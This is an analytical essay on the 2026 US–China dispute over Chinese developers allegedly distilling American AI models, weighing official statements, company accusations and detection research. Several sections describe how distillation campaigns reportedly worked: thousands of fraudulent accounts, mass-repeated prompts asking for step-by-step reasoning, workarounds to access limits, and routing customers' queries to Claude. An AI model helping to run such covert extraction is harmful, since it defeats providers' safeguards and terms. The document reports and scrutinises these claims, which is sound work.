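Guo had praised the achievements of China's AI industry without saying where they came from. Liang and Hu tried to show that they came from Chinese laboratories. They rejected the claim that China's progress "hinges on" distillation or on the misappropriation of American technology. That claim is broader and easier to refute than the one in the memo, where Kratsios accused certain entities of running campaigns but did not say how much of China's progress depended on them. Refuting it would not disprove his accusation, because a company could have run the campaigns whether it gained a little or a great deal from distillation.

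Their main example is R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Around that time, OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek might have used distillation to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. Liang and Hu reply that published research "soon challenged" the suggestion, and cite DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper on R1 in Nature, which they date to "September 2024". Nature published the paper in September 2025, about eight months after OpenAI's suggestion. The date Liang and Hu give is four months before R1's release, which they themselves put in January 2025.

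The wrong date doesn't affect their point. They cite Lewis Tunstall, a machine-learning engineer who reviewed the paper, for the view that DeepSeek's reasoning methods were advanced enough not to rely on distilling OpenAI's systems. This is the near-denial mentioned above, and an outside reviewer's opinion carries more weight than a spokesperson's. But Tunstall's opinion concerns only OpenAI and R1, a model from January 2025. It has no bearing on Anthropic's complaint in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had distilled Claude.

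Liang and Hu also offer evidence of China's scientific strength. An earlier DeepSeek paper on processing long texts was chosen from more than 8,300 submissions for a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. According to Liang and Hu, more than half of the first authors of accepted papers at that meeting worked at Chinese institutions. These facts are strong evidence that Chinese researchers can do original work, but they don't establish where a particular company got its training data, since a laboratory with excellent researchers can still save money by training on the answers of another company's model.

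Writers at Fudan University offer a better, more technical version of the argument. They grant that distillation is a shortcut and can bring a student model close to its teacher on particular tasks, but they point out that it does not transfer a model's architecture (the design of the network) or the engineering that makes it cheap to run. Claude's answers to questions about tax law, for example, don't reveal how Claude is built. The writers list Chinese inventions in these areas, including two from DeepSeek: multi-head latent attention, which compresses the working memory a model needs for the text it has already read, and sparse attention, which lets a model concentrate on the relevant parts of a long document. If those inventions account for much of DeepSeek's low prices, Kratsios was wrong to suggest that distillation explains how foreign companies can sell comparable products so cheaply.

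The list gives DeepSeek too much credit for the "mixture of experts" architecture, in which only some parts of a network process each piece of text. DeepSeek developed its own version, but Hinton and three colleagues described the basic idea in 1991.

Fudan's writers also note that developers have made more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, the open-weight family of the Chinese company Alibaba, compared with 27,000 from Meta's Llama. They call this open-source ecosystem a "powerful counterweight" to the story about distillation. Its size shows that developers find Chinese models useful, but doesn't show how anyone trained them. Kratsios had complained that distilled models can look good and sell well, so he would have expected them to be popular.

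The essay comes closer than any other Chinese piece from these weeks to admitting that distillation had been useful. In its most revealing sentence, the writers predict that the American measures will, in the short term, raise costs late in training and cause "a gap in the supply of high-quality synthetic data". They do not say whose supply, but measures against foreign distillation could hardly leave such a gap unless developers outside the United States had been using a good deal of data from American models. The writers add that the shortage may push developers to innovate faster. Even if they are right about this and about the originality of Chinese architectures, their forecast implies that distillation had helped.

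### Americans do the same

Liang and Hu make this claim mainly by insinuation. They write that outsiders rarely ask whether American companies distil their competitors, because those companies keep their models closed and publish few technical details. The complaint is fair, since DeepSeek describes its methods in papers that its critics can search for awkward passages, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclose much less. But secrecy isn't evidence of distillation, and Liang and Hu had criticised Washington for making accusations that it couldn't support.

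As their one concrete example, Liang and Hu write that researchers found Claude sometimes said DeepSeek had developed it when asked in Chinese what it was. They call this ironic and imply that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. But Claude may have answered this way only because the internet contains a lot of Chinese text in which a chatbot introduces itself as DeepSeek, and some of it got into Claude's training data. For the same reason, a Chinese model introducing itself as Claude would not prove that it had been distilled from Claude.

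Fudan's writers cite Alpaca and Vicuna, which university researchers in California trained with material from OpenAI's models. They also cite Cursor's use of Kimi and the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors over pirated books. They see a double standard in Americans calling the practice "theft" only when Chinese companies do it. None of these cases involves an American company using disguised accounts to distil a closed Chinese model, which would be the closest parallel to what Kratsios alleged, but they can still make the American companies look hypocritical.

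Before the memo, China Daily's editorial *AI and data governance not zero-sum game* (2026), published on March 30, cited the Cursor case as good news. It said that Silicon Valley developers who choose Chinese models "are voting with their code", and argued that two countries that build on each other's work cannot sensibly cut themselves off from each other. It did not suggest that Cursor had done anything wrong, or use the word "distillation". After the memo, Fudan's essay used the same case to allege hypocrisy. The editorial's use of the case was sounder, since Moonshot AI had published the model for others to build on.

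The claim that the accusation is groundless is also hard to reconcile with Guo's answer. If Americans and Chinese both distil each other's models, the accusation has some basis, even if it is hypocritical or the practice is harmless.

### Sanctions as the real aim

Guo had told the United States to stop containing China, and the commentators explained how the memo was supposed to help contain it. Xu lists the existing restrictions (chip controls, company blacklists and scrutiny of American investment abroad) and writes that the memo "fits neatly into this architecture". Xu argues that Washington can punish more things by presenting a common technique as a danger, and borrows a line from Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, who said that national security isn't a basket that anything can be tossed into.

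Liang and Hu say Washington had two motives: to damage the reputation of Chinese AI and so reduce its influence abroad, and to create "a policy rationale for expanded sanctions" on Chinese AI companies. As evidence, they write that Kratsios issued the memo on April 23, the same day the House Foreign Affairs Committee "introduced" a bill to identify and sanction foreign entities that distil American models. They say this timing suggests "a coordinated push".

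Science and Technology Daily makes a second factual error, about the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Next Web reported that the bill's sponsors introduced it on April 15, eight days before the memo. According to Fudan University, the committee approved it on April 22, so it had already left the committee by the day of the memo. The newspaper put the article on its website on May 18, credited only to "Staff Reporters", with this mistake and the one about Nature still in it.

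Correcting the dates weakens the argument less than one might expect. Fudan's writers also allege coordination, and they get the dates right. On April 22 the committee approved a package of three bills, two of which concerned chips and chipmaking machines. The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on "Stealth Stealing" by China the same day, and the memo came out a day later. By then the American companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum. These events show that opposing distillation had become a popular cause in Washington, but not that anyone planned the sequence. Congressional committees set their own calendars, and the companies had been complaining since February.

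The grouping of the bills supports Xu's case more than the timing does. The committee dealt with model theft alongside chip controls, as though they were parts of one policy towards China. Fudan's writers found a similar link in Anthropic's February announcement, in which the company accused three Chinese labs and used the episode to argue for controls on chip exports to China. Such controls affect every Chinese developer, including the many that nobody has accused. A company that wanted only to stop the copying would have less reason to ask for them, although Anthropic could reply that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

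Still, the commentators infer too much from the American interest in penalties. One would expect the House bill whether the Americans believed the accusation or had invented it to harm a rival. To tell which, one would have to know whether the campaigns took place, and the commentators mostly avoid that subject.

Fudan's writers distrust even the memo's friendlier passages. They quote Kratsios's promise to support American industry "in making frontier AI broadly accessible to users worldwide", and conclude that he wants foreigners to have access to AI on American terms. That reading is probably correct, since governments, presumably including China's, commonly want other countries to buy their companies' products.

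Xu focuses more on the harm such a policy would do. He argues that if nobody knows where legitimate research ends, researchers may avoid working with foreign colleagues and companies may duplicate one another's work, with the worst effects in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. Xu adds that Washington would be weakening itself, because American companies grew strong by attracting foreign talent and absorbing foreign ideas. But the memo restricted no research or collaboration. It gives no cause for worry to a university group that distils its own model, or an open-weight one whose licence allows it. Xu's concern is more reasonable when applied to measures that might come later, particularly if officials drop Kratsios's adjectives, as headline writers quickly did.

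In June, writers for People's Daily Online, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, looked for the motive for the memo in American domestic politics. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) starts with a report in the American magazine Wired about Build American AI, a group that had paid for messages promoting AI and stoking fear of China. The group is linked to a political fund whose donors include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. This suggests that some Americans profit from alarm about China, but it does not suggest that the alarm over distillation is false. Later that month, People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026) accused American institutions, companies and politicians of "fabricating false narratives" about Chinese AI. In it, Cui Yige contrasted this with Trump's visit in May, when he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their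 governments.

Academics in China were sometimes more careful. *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (Xiao, 2026) discusses a House committee report titled "Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must". Xiao Qian, deputy director of a centre for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wrote there on May 2 that such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". Guo had said eight days earlier that the American claims had no basis at all.

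## How the Chinese government's argument changed after April

In February 2026, two months before the memo, China's foreign ministry had no public position on distillation. Bloomberg reported OpenAI's accusation against DeepSeek on February 12, according to a Hoover Institution list of news stories (2026). The ministry's transcript of the next day's briefing, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on February 13, 2026* (2026), contains no question about the accusation, and Bloomberg's reporter asked about a Chinese fishing boat that Japan had seized.

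The ministry then stopped its briefings for the Spring Festival and took questions in writing. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Remarks from February 15 to 23, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains eight answers, which cover Ukraine, Tibet and Shein's dolls, among other topics, but not OpenAI or DeepSeek.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on February 23, the last day of the holiday break. When AFP asked about this the next afternoon, the spokesperson Mao Ning replied, "I'm not familiar with that", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 24, 2026* (2026). That may well have been true, since the announcement was about a day old and she had just returned from the holiday. At the same briefing, Reuters asked whether DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia chips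 that it should not have had. Mao said she wasn't familiar with that either, but added that China had "more than once made clear" its position on American chip exports. The ministry apparently had no established position on distillation to cite.

On March 26, a reporter from The Paper, a state-owned news site in Shanghai, praised a MiniMax model and asked the ministry to comment on China's progress in AI. Spokesperson Lin Jian credited "greater self-reliance and strength in science and technology" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on March 26, 2026*, 2026). He did not mention the complaint Anthropic had made about MiniMax a month earlier. Four weeks after the press conference, Guo called the White House's accusation groundless, without using the word "distillation".

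### The commerce ministry's statement of July 27

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. Five days later, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the administration would investigate whether Chinese models were "distilled from American models" and could impose sanctions if it found theft. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cited two Chinese experts in an immediate response, but the government took longer to respond.

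At the foreign ministry's briefing on Friday, July 24, two reporters asked about AI in connection with Xi's coming visit to the United States and a planned working group, but neither asked about distillation. Spokesperson Lin Jian referred both to the "important common understandings" that the two presidents had reached on AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2026*, 2026). Chinese officials cited those understandings in every later statement on distillation.

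China's Ministry of Commerce gave a fuller answer on July 27. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it that day under the title *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026). CSET described it as the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusations about Kimi K3, although the ministry named neither the model nor Moonshot.

Guo had urged the Americans to respect the facts but had not cited any. The commerce ministry said that Chinese companies had released their models very soon after the leading American ones, and that some Chinese models were already ahead. It did not explain why this mattered. Presumably, a short gap leaves little time for copying, because a copier has to wait for the original model to come out, collect its answers and then train on them.

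The argument is weak. A company can distil last year's Claude while it waits for this year's, and it can add Claude's answers late in training. A company that leads in some areas may still have distilled American models in others. An American official even drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact, telling Reuters in November that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap.

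The ministry also said that the American accusations had no legal basis, a point Guo had not made, but it cited no law. It added that "it is understood" (据了解) that many American AI companies had distilled Chinese models, but didn't name any of them or say how it knew.

In the Chinese text, the ministry put 蒸馏 ("distillation") in quotation marks when describing what Washington accused Chinese companies of, but not when it wrote that Americans had distilled Chinese models.

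The ministry then cited American businesses. Nearly 200 startups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-source models, and some large multinationals had described distillation as a widely used technique. This was shrewd, and much more useful in Washington than another complaint about smears. But the startups were worried about losing cheap models and had no special knowledge of how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

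Finally, the ministry made a threat, which Guo had not done in April. It said China would take "all necessary measures" against any action that caused substantive harm to its interests. Bessent had talked about sanctions, but the United States had not yet imposed any.

### The talks in Chengdu

American and Chinese officials also discussed distillation in private that month. Reuters described the talks in November, in a story that AsiaOne republished as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). At meetings in Chengdu, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators that Chinese developers were collecting the output of leading American models, and warned that some of this could amount to intellectual property theft.

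The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They also said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft, though they made no concrete commitments. No Chinese official had gone that far in public. The embassy had said in April that Beijing valued intellectual property, but it had not suggested that a Chinese AI company might have violated any.

This account needs some caution because, although three people told Reuters about the American warning, the description of the Chinese reply comes from a single American official. Neither the Commerce Department nor China's Cyberspace Administration responded to Reuters. "Open to acting" may also have been mere politeness, since it required nothing of the Chinese side and left it to decide what counted as theft. Still, an American official had little reason to invent a conciliatory answer.

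### Two answers on September 9

In an advisory published on September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. They added, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), that the companies did so "likely with Chinese government awareness", which Kratsios had not alleged in April.

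AFP asked Mao Ning about the advisory the next afternoon. The Paper's *美国指责中国AI公司蒸馏美企，外交部回应* (2026) reports that she said she had not read the specific report. She attributed China's progress to a high level of self-reliance in science and technology, and to openness and cooperation. Lin Jian had used almost the same words in March, so Mao was probably repeating an established line rather than replying to the advisory.

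Mao then asked the Americans not to make "untrue" (不实) accusations against China or smear it. She had just said that she had not read the report, which makes "untrue" a little odd, though she may have meant American accusations in general. Her tone was milder than Guo's. She "hoped" (希望) that Washington would act on what the two presidents had agreed, whereas Guo had used "urged", and she did not demand an end to containment. Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month, which may explain the milder tone. China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) made her sound tougher by saying that she "urged" the United States and leaving out that she had not read the report.

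The commerce ministry responded to the US cybersecurity advisory with a long, strongly worded statement that changed much of the argument it had made in July. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a Global Times report published shortly before midnight, summarised the statement. The newsletter Sinocism published the full text in Chinese and English as *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

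| Subject | Commerce ministry, July 27 | Commerce ministry, September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What it rejects | That Chinese companies rely on "distillation" and steal intellectual property | That Chinese companies distil American models on an "industrial scale" |
| The technique | American multinationals call it widely used | The ministry itself calls it common practice and "neutral" |
| Evidence from Chinese models | Close release dates, leading capabilities | None |
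| American companies | "It is understood" that many distil Chinese models | Their own research reports disclose it |
| American terms of service | Not mentioned | Unfair, especially the limits on where customers may be |
| Warning | "All necessary measures" against substantive harm | Countermeasures if Washington suppresses Chinese AI companies on the pretext of fighting distillation |

In July the ministry had left it to American companies to defend distillation. Now it defended the technique itself, saying that distillation lets models learn from one another, makes better use of human knowledge and helps developing countries catch up. State media had been calling distillation an ordinary method since before the memo, but the ministry went further than most commentators in appealing to developing countries. This appeal portrays the American companies as withholding something from poorer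 countries, and gives countries with no stake in the dispute a reason to side with Beijing.

The evidence for the double standard also looks better than in July because readers can check a company's research report, but the ministry didn't say which reports it meant. Its claim also lost accuracy in English. The Chinese text says American companies distil Chinese models extensively (大量蒸馏中国模型), while Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) says they distil "a large number of Chinese models".

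The attack on terms of service is the most important addition, because the American case depends on those terms, and breaking them looks less like theft if they are illegitimate. The government had ignored the terms until September, when it called them 霸王条款, literally "overlord clauses", a common Chinese expression for one-sided conditions that a customer cannot refuse.

However, the clause it singled out concerns where customers live. AsiaOne notes that OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. That restriction applies regardless of location, so a Chinese company could have a fair grievance about being refused service and still be violating it.

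Neither Mao nor the commerce ministry answered the allegation that the Chinese government probably knew. This was the only part of the advisory about the government's own conduct, and the only part it could address with authority. The closest reply came from Liu Wei, who runs a laboratory at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. He told Chen and Li that Washington was forcibly linking companies' technical work to the Chinese state and military.

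In the warning, the ministry used the word 遏压 ("to contain and suppress") about Chinese AI companies. Guo had used the same word in April about China's science and technology. Xinhua translated it this time as "suppress", and the phrase "technological coercion" did not reappear.

The warning was narrower than July's, covering only measures taken in the name of stopping distillation. It was also firmer, because the ministry promised retaliation (反制), whereas July's "necessary measures" could have meant almost anything, including a lawsuit or a complaint. The ministry did not say how it would retaliate. It evidently did not think the advisory called for retaliation, although it described the advisory as proof that Washington was suppressing competition. In the same paragraph, the ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" through the AI dialogue that the two presidents had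 agreed to hold.

### The People's Daily column

On September 21 People's Daily published a column by Zhong Sheng, a pen name the paper uses for its views on foreign policy. A Zhong Sheng column carries more weight than an ordinary commentary but is not a government statement. This one follows the commerce ministry's text closely, often sentence by sentence, and repeats the threat of countermeasures.

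The Zhong Sheng column makes only small additions. It quotes Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, who thinks building walls will not preserve the American lead. It places the ministry's complaint about access in a sequence of American restrictions, first on chips, then on computing power, and then on the models themselves. It also restores Mao's point about self-reliance, which the commerce ministry had left out in September.

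Zhong Sheng credits China's progress to its own efforts and to open cooperation, but also accuses American companies of shutting China out to monopolise the benefits of AI. Both claims can be true, but the more it matters that American companies refuse access, the less self-reliant Chinese developers appear. The phrase "openness and cooperation" only partly resolves this tension, because Anthropic did not agree to cooperate with anyone who used its models through disguised accounts.

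The government seems to have added little in public after that. When Guo complained about American pressure in November, he was talking about chips.

### Whether the claims fit together

When the July statement appeared, CSET wrote in a note to its translation that the ministry "flatly rejects the notion" that Chinese companies distilled American models, even as it argues that distillation is widespread in both countries.

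Both halves of that summary slightly overstate the text. The ministry complained that Washington accused Chinese companies of *relying on* distillation and of *stealing* intellectual property. Companies can use distillation without relying on it, so this complaint does not deny that they use it. The ministry itself said only that Americans had distilled Chinese models, and it never wrote in July that Chinese companies distil anything.

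A government can also deny an act and defend it without contradicting itself. Lawyers routinely argue that a client never signed a contract and that the contract was void anyway. The two positions conflict when the defence presupposes the act. The September statement comes close to this, because the ministry wrote that model companies around the world all use distillation, and Chinese companies are among them. But a company can distil its own models, so the statement is not an admission that anyone distilled Claude.

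A more natural reading, which reconciles the statements, is that Beijing denies theft but defends distillation itself. Its position would then be that Chinese companies, like everyone else, distil models, perhaps including American ones, and that the Americans are wrong to call this stealing.

Several passages support this. In September the ministry put quotation marks around "industrial-scale" but not around distillation. In the same statement it complained that Washington had threatened sanctions over "Chinese companies' distillation activities" (中国企业蒸馏行为), without adding "so-called" or quotation marks, as if both sides agreed that the activities took place. Zhong Sheng caricatured Washington's logic by writing that the practice becomes an attack "when Chinese companies do the same". The officials in Chengdu reportedly made this same distinction between a standard technique and theft. According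 to AsiaOne, Beijing also encourages distillation at home to make AI cheaper for Chinese industry, so it is unlikely to want to deny that Chinese companies use the technique. Its documents do not, however, tell companies to distil American models.

The ministry's July argument about release dates disputed the facts, at least in part. A short gap between two models could suggest that the copying didn't happen or mattered little, but it has no bearing on whether distillation is legal. CSET's summary therefore conveys the statement's general meaning, even if it overstates the wording.

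In September, the ministry wrote that the accusation was 于事无凭, roughly "without proof in fact", and 于法无据, "without basis in law". Like Guo's answer in April, this could mean only that Washington had not proved its case, though Xinhua's word "groundless" makes it sound more like a denial.

The charge of double standards is harder to defend because, like the commentators' version, it makes sense only if Chinese companies did distil American models. The ministry itself also stated the main difference between the two cases when it wrote that Chinese open-source models are open to companies worldwide, including American ones.

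The ministry's denial and its defence of distillation are therefore easier to reconcile in the September statement than in the July one. Between the two statements, the ministry dropped its only argument based on facts about Chinese models and greatly expanded its defence of the technique, but it never withdrew the denial. It may have kept both because it did not know what the companies had done, or because it wanted a denial for people who took the accusation to mean theft and a defence for those who understood the technology.

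Beijing also stopped repeating the embassy's April assurances about intellectual property. In September the commerce ministry did not mention the subject, and wrote of "global AI resources that should be openly and fairly accessible". To separate distillation from theft, Beijing would have to say which kinds of distillation a model's owner may forbid. Its officials reportedly accepted in Chengdu that there might be some such kinds, but its public statements do not identify any.

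## The evidence that Chinese companies distilled American models, and what they gained

A year before Guo called the American claims groundless, researchers at Alibaba published a paper on how they had trained Chinese models on text from OpenAI's models. So at least one Chinese company had reported distilling an American model. The paper has no bearing on the disguised accounts that Kratsios complained about. For evidence of those accounts, the public depends mostly on the American companies, which hold the records and have published only summaries.

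### Papers that anyone can read

Reuters found the Alibaba paper while reviewing more than 300 Chinese documents, including patents, job advertisements and company disclosures, for the November story that AsiaOne republished. The Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They then refined and scored the material and trained smaller versions of Qwen on it.

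Academics had done something similar a few months earlier. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a large Qwen model. They also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should share a programming job, which helped them train a smaller model to do the planning.

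This evidence is good but limited. The papers are public, and the researchers had no reason to invent an American teacher model. Alibaba, Meituan and the university did not respond when Reuters asked about the papers. But 10,750 examples is a small experiment, and the researchers disclosed their method openly.

Reuters also concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use in China. It described companies that write software to automate the process and specialists who prepare the training material. These practices are closer to the "industrial-scale" activity in the memo, but a company can automate distillation from a Chinese model just as easily as from Claude.

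An earlier Reuters review, republished by MyJoyOnline, found that distillation was also common among researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army. The review drew on material from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. This military use explains some of the alarm in Washington, but it has little to do with how DeepSeek or Moonshot AI trained their products.

### Anthropic's records

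Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of one request and the model's reply. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had identified each company "with high confidence" from IP addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, unnamed industry partners had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from some of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

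An accused company could offer two innocent explanations. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so many people there who just want a good chatbot buy access through resellers, and Anthropic acknowledged that the resellers' networks mix distillation with unrelated requests. The accused company's engineers might also use Claude to write ordinary code, as engineers elsewhere do.

Anthropic answered both by pointing to the pattern of the requests. It wrote that variations on a single prompt would arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill. It also described requests that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. Such responses are useful for teaching a model to reason, but it would be odd for a customer to want them in bulk. If this description is accurate, ordinary use doesn't explain the requests.

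Outsiders cannot check that accuracy, because Anthropic published only one sample prompt, which it said approximated the real ones, and no logs, account records or internet addresses. It may have had good reasons to withhold these records, since publishing them would show distillers how it catches them and could expose customers' data. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching its conclusion, because it competes with the companies it accused and argued in the same announcement for keeping advanced chips away from China.

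In September, Anthropic widened its accusations to seven Chinese companies in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, the largest campaign it had ever measured. It also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and shown the customers Claude's replies. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period and saved at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

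Some of the September evidence sounds stronger than February's because the companies reportedly used Claude to help with the distillation. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, then had Claude write the software that turned them into training data and monitor the training. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected from Claude. If Anthropic could read those requests, it could see what the data was for.

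Even so, Anthropic alone decided which requests to count and whom to blame for them. The Chinese government could check Anthropic's claims by ordering the companies to open their records. It would have reason to, because Anthropic says the requests passed to Claude included data from a Chinese police surveillance project and live credentials from several major Chinese companies. Beijing did not mention an inquiry in any of its 2026 statements about distillation.

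### OpenAI's letter

In a letter to the House select committee on China on February 12, eleven days before Anthropic's first announcement, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. It said it had detected new, disguised methods of getting around its defences, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had started raising the matter privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. This time it made the letter public, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank.

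The letter makes two main factual claims, which Reuters quotes in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*. OpenAI said it had watched accounts "associated with DeepSeek employees" develop ways around its access restrictions. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation. OpenAI could see the workarounds on its own servers, but the second claim is about code written at another company, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the quoted sentence how it learned of that code.

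Google also reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In written testimony for a House hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood said that Google, Anthropic and xAI had all accused Chinese companies of distillation in breach of their terms. Similar complaints from several companies with separate records are better evidence than a complaint from one company, although all of them compete with the developers they accuse.

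### The advisory of September 8

The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese AI companies. The agencies named six companies and said they had "extracted billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests", as quoted in *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) from the Chinese business publication Caixin Global.

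The advisory is much more specific than the April memo. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes the accusations against each company, and the table shows them beside Anthropic's counts. Anthropic measured the companies over different periods, so its September figures aren't a reliable way to rank them.

| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | US agencies, September 8 |
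|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok, since late 2024 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Claude and GPT, from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Ran a disguised reselling service; no count | Reasoning and other training data |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July | Claude and GPT-5, late 2025 |
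| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, by mid-2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Not named |
| SenseTime | Not named | Bought transcripts; no count | Not named |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Reasoning and coding, late 2025 to early 2026 |

The agencies went beyond Anthropic's findings by naming StepFun and describing the use of GPT, Gemini and Grok, which Anthropic could not have seen on its own servers. But their information may have come largely from the other American companies, since the White House had promised in April to exchange this kind of information with them. In that case, the advisory would show that the government found the companies' evidence convincing, but it would add little independent evidence.

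Outsiders can at least check the accusation against the models' release dates. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek had used American models, including Grok 4, to make training data for R1 and a model that CyberScoop calls "R3", presumably a slip for V3. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about six months after the original R1, so it could have helped only later versions of DeepSeek's models. This doesn't refute the accusation, because DeepSeek kept updating V3 and the agencies listed eleven other American models. But the list can't explain the original R1, which made DeepSeek famous.

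### What the accused companies answered

The accused companies have mostly not answered. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The Next Web reported that all six companies in the advisory ignored requests for comment, while Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

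A company's silence is weak evidence that it distilled American models, because possible sanctions give it good legal reasons to keep quiet whatever it did, and it may prefer to let its government speak. Still, some of the accusations would be easy to deny if they were false, such as the one that Moonshot passed its customers' questions to Claude, since Moonshot knows whether it did.

DeepSeek's earlier statement about V3's training data, which Satter recalled in April, is still the most specific reply on record. The web pages that DeepSeek said it had used contain a lot of text written by ChatGPT, so V3 could have learned from OpenAI's models without anyone at DeepSeek querying them. But the statement covers only one American company and one model from December 2024, and it does not address the accusation that DeepSeek collected answers from Claude in 2026.

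### Looking for traces in the models

Researchers could in principle determine whether one model was distilled from another without anyone's logs, if the student model kept recognisable traces of its teacher. Two groups looked for such traces in 2025.

Yehonatan Bitton, Elad Bitton and Shai Nisan, of the text-detection company Copyleaks, trained three classifiers to recognise the writing styles of Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI's models. They accepted a result only when all three classifiers agreed, which kept false alarms very low on text from those four families. When they tested text from models that the classifiers had never seen, the classifiers attributed 74.2% of the R1 texts to OpenAI.

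The same test gave a misleading result for Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The classifiers almost never agreed on text by Phi-4, which Copyleaks took as a sign that Microsoft had trained it independently. But Microsoft had openly used text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4 models to train it. The test can therefore miss distillation, and a similar style doesn't prove it, because R1 could have picked up OpenAI's style from the web.

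In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Sunbowen Lee and colleagues in China pressed models about who had made them and counted the contradictory answers. They also measured how closely the models' responses resembled those of GPT-4o. Most of the well-known models they tested showed strong signs of distillation. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance. The signs were stronger in base models, which are trained mostly on text from the web, than in finished models, as one would expect if much of the resemblance came from the web rather than from deliberate copying.

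It may be getting harder to tell which model a student model learned from, because, as Nathan Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today*, open-weight models are now good enough to act as teachers. For instance, a developer could distil an open-weight model that somebody else had trained on Claude's answers, and the result might sound like Claude although the developer never used Claude. So far, evidence from the models has not settled the dispute, and the case for the covert campaigns rests on records that outsiders can't see.

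### Why the size of the benefit matters

Even if the records are accurate, the companies could have gained a lot or very little. Kratsios conceded that the copies fall short of the originals, and the State Department repeated this in its cable to American diplomats. The agencies claimed in September that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of how the Chinese companies develop AI. Both claims could be true, but judging by CyberScoop's description of the advisory, the agencies inferred the importance of distillation largely from its scale. A company can collect an enormous amount of data without benefiting much from it.

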